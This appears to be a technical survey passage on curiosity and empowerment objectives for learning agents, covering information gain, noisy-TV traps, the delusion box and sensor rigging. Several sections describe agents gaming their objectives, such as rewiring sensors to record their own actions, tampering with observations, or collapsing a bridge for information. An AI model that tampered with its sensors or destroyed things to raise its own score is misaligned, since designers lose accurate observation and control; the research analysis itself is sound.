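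Even without noise, an entropy-seeking agent can go wrong if its hypotheses allow the world to end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely hypotheses and two actions. The first action produces an observation with probability 0.1, which is a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other. The second produces a 0 with probability 0.5 under both. Otherwise, the world ends. Only the first action can distinguish the hypotheses, but its value is 0.432 and the second's is 0.5, because the formula counts the missing probability as information to be gained. Rescaling the observation probabilities to add up to 1 corrects this, making the first action worth 1 bit and the second worth nothing.

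### What the information-seeking agent learns

A Bayesian agent with AIXI's starting weights eventually learns how well its policy works, but generally does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau et al. prove that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This matters for tampering because an agent that never tests its sensors may not know what they would show if it moved them.

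An agent can learn to predict without becoming certain. *AIXIjs* gives the example that emeralds might be green now but turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can rule this hypothesis out, and there are endless others like it.

The same 2013 paper shows that the agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau describes a trap where the agent would see the same thing whatever it did. An agent whose only goal was to predict its future could enter the trap and make perfect predictions from then on. The information-seeking agent gives this no value, because it would have nothing left to learn there. Orseau also expected it to leave a source of information from time to time and explore elsewhere before coming back, though he was less sure of this.

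No real computer can run these agents exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal version. The program's answers eventually become correct, though there is no general way to tell when that has happened.

### Hooked on noise

*AIXIjs* demonstrates the difference. Each agent started next to a tile that showed random observations from a set so large that each one was very improbable. The entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

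Suppose the agent knows everything about a 10 × 10 grid except which of the 100 squares contains a dispenser. Finding it provides at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information. A tile that picks one of 256 symbols at random has an entropy of 8 bits at every step, so an entropy-seeking agent values a single step there more than everything it could learn about the dispenser's location.

The demonstration shows what the two objectives favour, but not how trained agents behave. The agents had an explicit list of possible grids and a planning procedure, and the designer placed the noise where it would cause the most trouble.

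### Why rewriting observations teaches the agent nothing

Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge agent would not consistently use the delusion box, but only for an agent that already knew the true environment. A standard result called the data-processing inequality gives a simpler reason, which also covers an agent that is still learning. If $W$ is the unknown world, $o^e$ is the original observation and $d$ is the program in the box, then

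$$I(W; d(o^e)) \le I(W; o^e)$$

A program cannot add information about the world to an observation. An agent that doesn't use the box can run the same program in its own memory, so it learns at least as much as one that does. This holds over any number of steps if the agent knows how the box works and using the box changes nothing else.

At the MACHINE station from the earlier example, one look was worth 0.278 bits. A box that always showed 0 would reduce this to zero, but one that swapped 0 and 1 would leave it unchanged, because the agent could swap them back. An information-seeking agent therefore has no reason to avoid reversible tampering, even though it might mislead people watching the same display.

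Hibbard's caveat about boxes that produce random output still applies to an entropy-seeking agent. Suppose the box flips the machine's bit whenever a fair coin lands heads. The box's output then has a full bit of entropy at every step but contains no information about the machine. Orseau told MIRI that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'".

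An information-seeking agent can still be drawn to a box that it does not understand. The agent needed only one step to find out whether the box at the five stations was a dud, but a more complicated box could occupy it for much longer. Suppose a box plays back a recording of a million coin tosses. If the agent's hypotheses include every possible recording, each toss it hears is a new fact about the world and gives it one bit of information. Tosses of a live coin would look exactly the same but give it no information about the world. The theorem about noise does not rule out the agent seeking trivia, since the contents of a useless recording are as much a part of the world as anything its designers care about.

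The incentive to observe also fades as the agent comes to understand its world, as it did at the five stations. How soon this happens depends on the agent's hypotheses. The *AIXIjs* agent that ended up wandering at random had only the dispenser's location to learn. In another version it had separate beliefs about each square. There, it reached the dispenser after 72 steps and kept exploring. By step 200, it had long since visited every square it could reach and still had a little to learn. After $n$ visits to an empty square, its confidence that the square was empty was only

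$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

or 91% after nine visits.

Designers usually want an agent to do something besides learn. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, pursues reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. This fixes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too early, but it leaves the delusion box problem unsolved and could make it worse, because the agent may discover the box while exploring and use it when it goes back to pursuing reward.

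### The alarm and the display

An agent can neglect the world without tampering with anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspecting tells it whether the alarm will ever ring but keeps the machine's display off. Playing keeps the display on but doesn't tell it whether the alarm will ever ring.

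The display shows a digit and a colour. The agent chooses the digit by pressing one of two buttons, and the colour is random. The agent already knows these rules, so it can learn nothing from the display. In both modes, every second observation after the start shows whether the alarm is ringing.

To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history from one could stand in for the history from the other. They imagine a decoder that receives the first policy's history, without being told which world it came from, and tries to produce a history of the kind the second policy would have had. Its error is

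$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G\,\sup_Q\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the evidence the agent has, $T$ is the evidence to reproduce, $G$ is the decoder and $Q$ is the world. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The formula evaluates the best decoder in the world where that decoder does worst. One policy strictly dominates another if, given enough time, it can reproduce all of the other's finite histories to any desired accuracy, but the reverse is impossible.

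Inspecting strictly dominates playing, because an agent that inspected can copy down the alarm readings and generate the display's output from the known rules, while an agent that played cannot reproduce the answer it missed. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the error in reproducing the answer is $(1-s)/2$, so an agent that never inspects has an error of 0.5, no better than guessing.

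This standard is demanding because the formula uses the agent's error in the worst world, which is always one where the alarm rings after the agent has stopped watching. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior in which the alarm has an even chance of never ringing, and each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent alarm readings, an agent that played would put the probability of a later ring at 1 in 1,025, but its error would still be 0.5. By its own beliefs, the agent would have almost answered the question, though it would have had to wait for an answer it could have had immediately.

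### Which objectives choose to inspect?

Count-based rewards are higher for observations the agent has seldom made. Here, the reward for seeing a label that has appeared $N$ times before is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, so it gets a total reward of at most 22 over 100 steps, compared with at least 24 if it presses the second play button throughout. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips the inspection if the agent plans for 64 steps or more.

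Entropy-seeking agents also skip inspection, no matter how little they discount the future. The first observation has 2 bits of entropy in either mode, though one of those bits is an answer only if the agent inspects. After that, as long as the display is on, its random colour adds another bit each time it appears.

Maximising empowerment also leads the agent to play, but for a different reason. The two buttons let the agent decide which digit appears, so it has 1 bit of empowerment over the active display and none over the alarm or a display that is off. It averages half a bit per step if it plays and nothing if it inspects. The result is the same for any number of actions ahead, provided the calculation counts only the last sensor reading. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore keeps its controls working and gives up an answer it could have had.

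Discounted information gain favours inspection at every discount rate. The advantage depends on timing, because both policies eventually gain the same 2 bits about the alarm. The expected discounted totals, in bits, are:

| Value of each step relative to the one before | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 1 (no discount) | 2 | 2 |

Without a discount, the agent here has no reason to choose inspection, even though removing the discount might seem like a way to make an agent more patient and thorough.

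Viteri and colleagues also test rewards for how far the agent's beliefs move. These seem similar to information gain, and they favour inspection in the alarm example. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once gives a reward of 1.875. Learning one bit gives a reward of 1, so learning three in succession gives 3, and the agent gives up the fourth bit. Information gain avoids this mistake because it gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

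The table shows the eventual error of the policies that maximise each objective. A range means that policies with different errors are tied for best. The examples differ, so the sizes of the errors cannot be used to rank the objectives.

| Objective | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based reward, over 64 steps or more | Alarm | 0.5 |
| Count-based reward, unlimited total or long-run average | Alarm | 0 to 0.5 |
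| Entropy-seeking, discounted | Alarm | 0.5 |
| Sensor empowerment, discounted or long-run average | Alarm | 0.5 |
| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | 0 |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Alarm | 0 to 0.5 |
| Information gain, undiscounted or lightly discounted | Four bits | 0 |
| Movement of beliefs, undiscounted or discounted | Alarm | 0 |
| Movement of beliefs, undiscounted or lightly discounted | Four bits | 0.5 |
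| Varied actions and next states, discounted | Five-state world | 0.33 |
| Varied states visited, discounted | Three-state world | 0.5 |
| Distinguishable skills | Five-state world | 0.25 to 0.5 |

In each of the last three examples, one opening action reveals an unknown bit and the others reveal nothing about it. The agent that seeks varied states never takes the revealing action. It picks a state at random, goes there and stays, because this makes its location vary widely across runs, even though it varies little within each run.

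All these results concern agents that maximise their objective exactly. An agent that failed to do so might inspect by accident. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents.

### When there are finitely many possible worlds

The undiscounted total fails on the alarm because there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a finite set of worlds if the agent starts by giving each one some probability. Let $\beta_t$ be the agent's beliefs after $t$ steps, $\beta_0$ its starting beliefs, and $\Psi$ any continuous, strictly convex function of beliefs. Then the score

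$$J_\Psi = \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\beta_t)\big] - \Psi(\beta_0)$$

is higher for any policy that strictly dominates another. If some policy can reproduce the evidence from every other, the policies with the highest score are exactly the ones that can do this. Setting $\Psi$ to the negative of entropy makes $J_\Psi$ the total information gain.

The proof requires a least likely world. If that world has probability $a$, a decoder with an average error of $\varepsilon$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in any world. For example, when $a$ is 1% and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any world is at most 0.01. The proof doesn't apply to the alarm, which has no least likely world because the probability of a delay shrinks towards zero as the delay gets longer.

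If the alarm had only ten possible delays, inspecting and playing would still tie on total information gain, but the tie would be correct because both would lead to the same knowledge. An agent that played would get ten silent readings, which would prove that the alarm was never going to ring. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes. An agent with a finite but enormous list of worlds might take far longer to learn the answer than its designers were willing to wait, so discounting is still useful.

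For infinite sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a different score, which adds up the errors in reproducing a long list of possible experiments. It always rewards a strict improvement, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds against a close relative of information gain that uses squared probabilities. The new score led to lower errors in 18 cases, higher errors in two, and ties in two. They designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and the new score had never won in an earlier benchmark, so there is little evidence yet that it is better in practice.

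### Experiments that cannot be undone

Sometimes no policy can learn everything. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and permanently prevents it from learning the other. The 2013 theorem about untaken actions does not cover this loss because it applies only to what could still happen from the point the agent has reached, while the new criterion also counts opportunities the agent has already lost.

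Experiments can also destroy things that people value. Suppose a bridge has one weak point, which is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Loading the bridge until it collapses would reveal the weak point, providing 3 bits of information. A careful survey would provide 2 bits and leave the bridge standing. An information-seeking agent would choose the collapse unless it expected to lose more than one bit of later information as a result, and it would value any people on the bridge only as sources of information.

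The theorem about traps does not protect them, because a trap in this theory is a place where the agent can learn nothing more. The theorem also does not stop the agent from taking risks. Suppose a room contains 3 bits of information, but there is a 1% chance that entering it will trap the agent. If there are 10 bits left to learn elsewhere, the agent expects to gain 2.97 bits and lose 0.1, so it goes in. If there are 1,000 bits left elsewhere, the expected loss is 10 bits, so it stays out. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it has less left to learn elsewhere.

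## What do curiosity-trained agents do with a source of noise?

An exact information-seeking agent ignores noise because it knows which observations could change the weights on its hypotheses. An agent that models the world with a large neural network has no such list of hypotheses. Its information gain is the expected change in its beliefs about the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$I(\theta; s_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)\big]$$

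*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2016) points out that the updated belief $p(\theta\mid s_{t+1})$ is generally too hard to compute. Researchers therefore train curious agents on substitutes for information gain, some of which reward noise.

### Four substitutes

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its model's best forecast is 0.5.

The simplest substitute is prediction error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the agent forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin, it gets a reward of 0.25 on every toss. An agent trained on this reward behaves much like an entropy-seeking agent, because the reward never fades where outcomes are random.

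A second method uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. Another network learns to copy that list, and the reward is the copying error. The same observation always produces the same list, so a coin flip stops producing reward once heads and tails are both familiar. But a screen of 200 random black or white pixels can show $2^{200}$ different images, so it may keep producing reward for as long as the agent watches.

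The third reward is the disagreement among several networks that predict the same outcome. For the coin, this reward fades if their predictions all settle near 0.5, because the networks then agree.

The fourth is learning progress, the fall in the model's error after training. The reward from watching a coin depends on which toss the agent uses to measure that error. Suppose training on a toss moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome. If the agent measures its error on the toss it has just trained on, the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent receives an average reward of 0.05 per toss forever. If it uses a fresh toss, the average error is 0.5 both before and after training, so the average reward is zero.

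### A world that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several of these rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. Each square in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary and takes 35,000 steps, and its model learns to predict what each square shows. The table gives the model's average error on the left half. A model that predicted grey for every pixel would score 7.07.

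| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random-network error on the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visiting squares it has seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Improvement on the pattern it just trained on | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random-network error on its position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
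| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The prediction-error agent moved into the noisy half within a few thousand steps and learned almost nothing about the other half. The random-network reward worked much better when its input was the agent's position, which contains no noise. However, designers can use this solution only if they know which inputs are free of noise.

An agent rewarded for improvement learned a worse model than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to estimating a square's noise from a single observation, which is unreliable. The coin example suggests another cause. An agent that measures improvement on the pattern it just trained on will seem to improve even when the pattern is random.

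The paper's own method adds a second network, called a critic, which learns how much error usually remains after the model has trained on a square. The agent's reward is the model's current error minus this estimate. The critic learns quickly because it only has to learn how hard each square is to predict. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy squares was within 5% of the true value. If the critic underestimates the noise in a square, the agent keeps returning there, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate.

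Over the last 5,000 steps, this agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random and 95% for one that knew the true noise level. Its final error was only about a fifth lower than with random movement, which does well on a grid with no obstacles.

### Noise on demand

In that grid, the agent has to walk to the noise. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) instead let agents create it themselves in three grid puzzles similar to DoorKey. Whenever an agent used the "drop" action, which did not help solve the puzzles, the floor or an orb in its view changed to random colours. The agents received no reward for solving the puzzles, and the researchers counted how often they solved them anyway.

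With the noise available, five of the seven methods dropped to almost no successes in all three puzzles. These included prediction error, the random network and a method that seeks varied states, which had solved the hardest puzzle without noise about twice as often as any method based on disagreement. The two methods that kept succeeding both rewarded disagreement among five networks. One was an existing method, Plan2Explore, and the other was the paper's own, which also deducts whatever the agent expects to have learned earlier in the same plan. But another method, which multiplied disagreement by a novelty bonus, was among the five that failed.

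The noise reduced exploration less in a task where a robot arm explored the settings of a button puzzle. Pressing the centre button changed the robot's colours at random, but the random-network agent still explored most of what it had explored without noise. This may be because pressing that button was also part of the puzzle, so an agent attracted to the noise would still make some progress.

### The noisy TV

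These tests are based on an old thought experiment about a curious agent that finds a television showing static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues had trained prediction-error agents in dozens of video games without noticing the problem, so they built a maze with such a television to produce it (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018).

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

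The experiment used two kinds of curiosity reward. One was the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. The other was the error in predicting features that a network had learned by working out which action the agent had taken. Such features should leave out anything the agent cannot affect, but that doesn't help when the agent has a remote control that changes the noise.

The TV drastically slowed learning in both cases. Burda and colleagues add that agents "do sometimes converge" on reaching the goal consistently if trained for long enough. They do not say how many did, and a count would not have given a reliable rate because their curves normally average only three runs.

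Changing the channel is a mild form of input control, in which the agent chooses when something unpredictable appears but not what it will be. It isn't sensor tampering, because the agent's camera accurately shows what is on the TV. Metoyer compares the TV to the button that resets an agent's needs, but the reward available from the button is limited, unlike the reward from prediction error.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a similar trap already built into the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and returns. A prediction-error agent drove in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new locations nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of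 the car, so the score alone would not have shown that the agent was exploring much less of the maze.

### Three ways to discount noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues try to separate noise from ignorance. Their network forecasts both the next observation and how much it is likely to vary, and the reward is

$$r = (\text{prediction error})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ sets how much it counts. With $\eta = 1$, the coin pays 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 once the network has learned its variance. They tested the method in Super Mario and Space Invaders, where one extra action replaced the next frame of the game with random photographs. It did better than the random network and two kinds of prediction error, although the random network did better when there was no noise.

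The method can also fail if the network mistakes a difficult pattern for noise, because the agent then gets no reward for learning it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which a curious agent is meant to explore.

In another approach, the model tries to reconstruct each outcome in hindsight, using a summary of whatever was random about it. For the coin, the summary would be the result of the toss, so the model would make no error and the agent would get no reward. The summary must leave out everything the agent could have learned to predict, or the agent would get no reward for learnable events either.

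The third approach rewards only improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's error on a new observation. Because the model has not yet trained on that observation, the coin yields no reward on average. In a test on handwritten digits, the reward for random pairs of images faded after about 150 training steps. The variance method took about 400 steps and gave the random pairs more reward in the meantime.

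Hou and colleagues also tested agents in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. An extra control let the agent freeze the car and replace its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each agent explored, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
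| Random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The improvement reward lost the least, but its results with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so the test does not show that it beats disagreement. Some of the losses may also have a cause other than attraction to noise. An agent that set the extra control at random would freeze the car about half the time, so it would explore less even if it were indifferent to what it saw.

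In a three-dimensional maze, agents saw a random photograph instead of their usual view when they stood idle. The agent rewarded for improvement reached 1,340 of the 2,176 possible positions, more than any other agent in the test.

### What the approximations lose

Joseph and colleagues assume that the amount of noise is the same everywhere. Exact information gain subtracts this noise from the agent's total uncertainty, but subtracting a constant doesn't change which plan is best, so the agent can maximise its total uncertainty instead, which is the entropy-seeking objective. The method avoids the usual attraction to noise because it calculates uncertainty from the networks' average forecasts, which contain no noise once the networks agree.

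How well disagreement between networks resists noise depends on how well the networks have learned, though Joseph and colleagues describe it as immune "by construction". A random image also feeds into the next forecast, and networks that have never seen the image may disagree about what follows. An exact agent that had learned that the screen showing these images affects nothing else would ignore it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) report in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that disagreement withstood noise in their grid puzzles but was not reliable in general.

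A small set of networks can also make an agent stop exploring too soon. Learning which of five networks is right provides at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, and one observation may be enough to identify it. Joseph and colleagues change the formula to avoid this problem, although the result is no longer a strict upper limit on information gain. Without the change, a simulated four-legged robot soon stopped reaching new parts of its maze during training.

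The reward in *VIME* is how far an approximate belief about the network moves after each observation, divided by a typical recent movement. Suppose nothing is left to learn, but noise still moves the approximate belief by 0.001. If that is also the typical movement, the agent receives a reward of 1, although the exact information gain would be zero.

Neural networks also forget, which an exact Bayesian agent never does. Suppose an agent's error in one room falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as it learns, earning it a total reward of 0.4. It then trains elsewhere until the network has forgotten the room. If the reward covers only what the agent is currently observing, the agent is not penalized for forgetting and can earn another 0.4 by going back and relearning the room. Bhaskara and Wang note that rewards based only on the latest observation may not prevent this forgetting, but their experiments do not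 test whether agents learn to exploit it.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an idealised version of their reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain. An agent that learns something therefore always gets some reward, but the result does not rule out a large reward for learning very little.

### Choosing what the sensor shows

The MountainCar control and the extra action in Super Mario are closer to sensor tampering than the TV is, because they let the agent replace its observation without changing the world. Some curious agents clearly did worse when they could do this. But the agents could choose only when to replace an observation, and the replacement was always random. None of these experiments let an agent choose what a false observation contained, as the delusion box does, or permanently alter a sensor.

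If these agents could program the box, the coin example suggests that a prediction-error agent would make it produce noise, as an entropy-seeking agent would. An agent rewarded for improvement would ignore the noise, but it might program the box to show an endless series of patterns, each just difficult enough to be worth learning. It would then keep learning without finding out anything about the world outside the box.

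Designers sometimes avoid noise by deciding in advance what the agent should ignore. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), an agent shares its world with butterflies that move at random. The novelty reward counts the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not the butterflies' positions. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether the agent would actively avoid a persistent source of noise. Choosing the inputs by hand is also harder when the agent can tamper with them, because it may be able to add noise to the inputs its designers chose.

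## Would an agent that seeks control rig its own sensors?

Unlike any of the curious agents, an agent that maximises empowerment would gain from choosing what a false observation shows. At the five stations, the agent preferred BOX, which showed whatever bit the agent chose, to a lamp with a faulty sensor. The advantage there was less than half a bit, but it grows quickly when the agent plans several steps ahead.

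### Counting cells and counting sequences

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, measure how much information a sequence of $n$ actions can carry into the sensor reading that follows it:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n\mid s)$$

The agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance, and only the last reading counts.

In one example, the agent lives on an endless grid. At each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is, and its sensor reports its position. Chance plays no part, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach:

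$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$$

Five steps reach 61 cells, which gives $\log_2 61 = 5.93$ bits.

However, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of five actions, so many of them end in the same cell. Going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north. Suppose the agent rewires its sensor to show a record of its last five actions instead of its position. Every sequence then produces a different reading, and its empowerment becomes

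$$\log_2 3{,}125 = 5\log_2 5 = 11.61 \text{ bits}$$

No sensor could give a higher score, because there are no more sequences to tell apart. The agent has nearly doubled its score but can still reach only 61 cells.

| Steps planned | Position sensor (bits) | Record of actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 11.61 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 46.44 |
| 100 | 14.30 | 232.19 |

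An agent that plans one step ahead gains nothing from rewiring its sensor, because its five actions already lead to five different cells. An agent that plans two or more steps ahead gains only if the rewired sensor keeps a fairly complete record of its actions. A sensor that showed only the latest action would give 2.32 bits at any horizon, so this agent would do better with the position sensor.

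Rewiring its sensor would change how the agent behaves. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze, where it ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on how many cells were within reach. An agent that senses its position therefore has a reason to leave a dead end for a junction. If it rewired the sensor to record its own actions, its empowerment would be 11.61 bits in every cell, and it would lose that reason to move.

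This argument follows from the definition, and two papers come close to making it. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, also from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues list two ways for an agent to increase its empowerment, which are moving somewhere less noisy and modifying its own sensors and actuators. They are thinking of evolution, but one of their examples looks a lot like a rigged sensor. If eyes use up resources, animals that live in total darkness should lose them. But if an animal could produce a flash that its own eyes could see, maximising empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

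Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can sense every action it has taken. They find that its empowerment is the same everywhere, equal to the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. They are concerned that this gives the agent no basis for preferring one place to another. They also show that empowerment can be infinite if actions and sensor readings are real numbers and the sensor copies each action without noise.

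### Can a different score remove the incentive?

One possible remedy is to measure the agent's influence over the world instead of over its sensors. Early work effectively did this by assuming that the agent could see the whole state of the world, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. But a record of the agent's actions is also part of the world. An agent that built a machine to log its moves could produce 3,125 different logs, so it would score at least 11.61 bits even if it never read them.

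The incentive disappears if only the agent's position counts and its model distinguishes that position from the position sensor's reading. The log then adds nothing, and five steps are worth 5.93 bits whatever the sensor shows. Designers therefore have to choose which part of the world matters, just as they do when giving an agent a goal about the world.

Specifying the sensor in advance offers less protection. If the agent cannot add a sensor but can control what an existing one shows, the number of possible readings limits its score. A position sensor with 10,000 readings could encode all 3,125 sequences, so rigging it would still give a score of 11.61 bits. A sensor with 100 readings can carry at most 6.64 bits, so rigging it would add only 0.71 bits. If the sensor had 61 readings, one for each cell within reach, rigging it would add nothing.

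Tampering might also be dangerous, because an agent that has replaced its view of the world can't see threats, and a destroyed agent has zero empowerment from then on. Suppose replacing the position sensor exposes the agent to a 1% chance of destruction at each step, while keeping it is safe. If the agent adds up its five-step empowerment over 100 steps, it gets 736 bits on average with the rigged sensor and 593 with the original. Over 200 steps, it gets 1,005 with the rigged sensor and 1,186 with the original. Keeping the original sensor becomes the better choice at about 154 steps.

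This danger discourages the agent from rigging its position sensor only if it would have to replace that sensor. An agent that could keep the sensor and add a record of its actions would score 11.61 bits and still detect threats in advance. Adding a sensor never lowers empowerment, because two readings together carry at least as much information about the agent's actions as one.

An agent scored on its position has another reason to keep its original sensors working. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows where it is, its moves lead to four predictable positions, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict what reading any move will produce, and its empowerment is zero. A record of actions would remove this reason too, because the record is the same wherever the agent starts.

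### The choice of sensor determines what the agent seeks

Even an honest sensor affects what the agent tries to control. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their open grid and calculated five-step empowerment near it:

| The box | The agent senses | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place | Its own position, with or without the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Pushable | Only its own position | 5.93 everywhere |
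| Pushable | Its own position and the box's | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An agent that can see and push the box has a reason to approach it, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. An agent that cannot see the box is indifferent to it. If the box is fixed, it only blocks the agent's way, so the agent does better away from it.

Salge and colleagues suggest using this effect to direct an agent. For example, designers who want it to move around could count only its location in its score. An agent that can choose its own sensors could use the same effect to change its task. It could stop sensing objects it cannot affect, since they add nothing to its score, even if they matter to the designers.

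Klyubin and colleagues also used simulated evolution to design sensors that maximised four-step empowerment. The agent lived on a grid with a signal that was strongest at the centre. Each sensor compared the signal at up to 20 nearby points and reported which was strongest. The best sensors near the centre showed the source's direction and rough distance, while those further away showed only its direction. One sensor near the centre reached 4.322 bits, the most that a sensor with 20 possible readings can carry.

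This experiment shows that selection for empowerment can redesign sensors, and here the result was useful. But evolution could change only where each sensor sampled the signal. It could not connect the agent's actions directly to the readings, so the experiment did not test whether selection would favor sensors that record the agent's own actions over sensors that measure the world.

### Noise and rivals

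Noise lowers empowerment by making different actions harder to tell apart. When an agent's action is a real number with average power $P$ and the sensor adds ordinary bell-curve noise with power $N$, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

If $P$ is 15 and $N$ is 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If a second agent adds interference with a power of 4, the total noise rises to 5 and the first agent has only 1 bit. It could double its empowerment by stopping the interference.

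An empowerment-maximising agent therefore has a reason to calm its surroundings, or to go somewhere calmer. Unlike a prediction-seeking agent, it gains nothing from a dark room where nothing responds to it. It needs an environment where each action has a predictable result and different actions have different results.

Salge and colleagues warn that an agent with an incomplete model may mistake an unfamiliar place for a noisy one and stay away, even though exploring might show that it could control the place well. This resembles the alarm example, in which an empowerment-maximising agent gave up an answer to keep its buttons working.

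In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the others' actions as interference. In one simulation, an elastic tendon links the tips of two pendulums. Each agent applies force to its own pendulum and measures empowerment by how much it can affect that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restricted the weaker pendulum. When the agents were about equally strong, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment there than the dominant agent in an unequal pair.

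The stronger agent was not instructed to restrain the other. But neither agent could damage the other's motor or cut the tendon, so the simulation does not show whether an agent would deliberately disable a rival.

In a second simulation, 125 agents moved as a flock. Under the usual flocking rules, they gradually aligned with one another and lost control over their own headings. When each maximised its own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed higher than under the usual rules, although the flock became less uniform. Maximising control does not always make the surroundings simpler.

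### Staircases, bridges and dams

The 2014 experiments by Salge and colleagues let an agent rebuild a world of blocks inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. For each possible action, it tested 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the resulting state and counted how many different locations it reached. It then took the action with the highest count.

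The first world was a 3 × 3 column with five layers of earth and three layers of empty space above them. What happened to it depended on how the agent could move:

- A flying agent dug out the centre and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way.
- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases, which let it reach more levels.
- An agent that could not climb usually left the world alone, because it would have been unable to get out of a hole.

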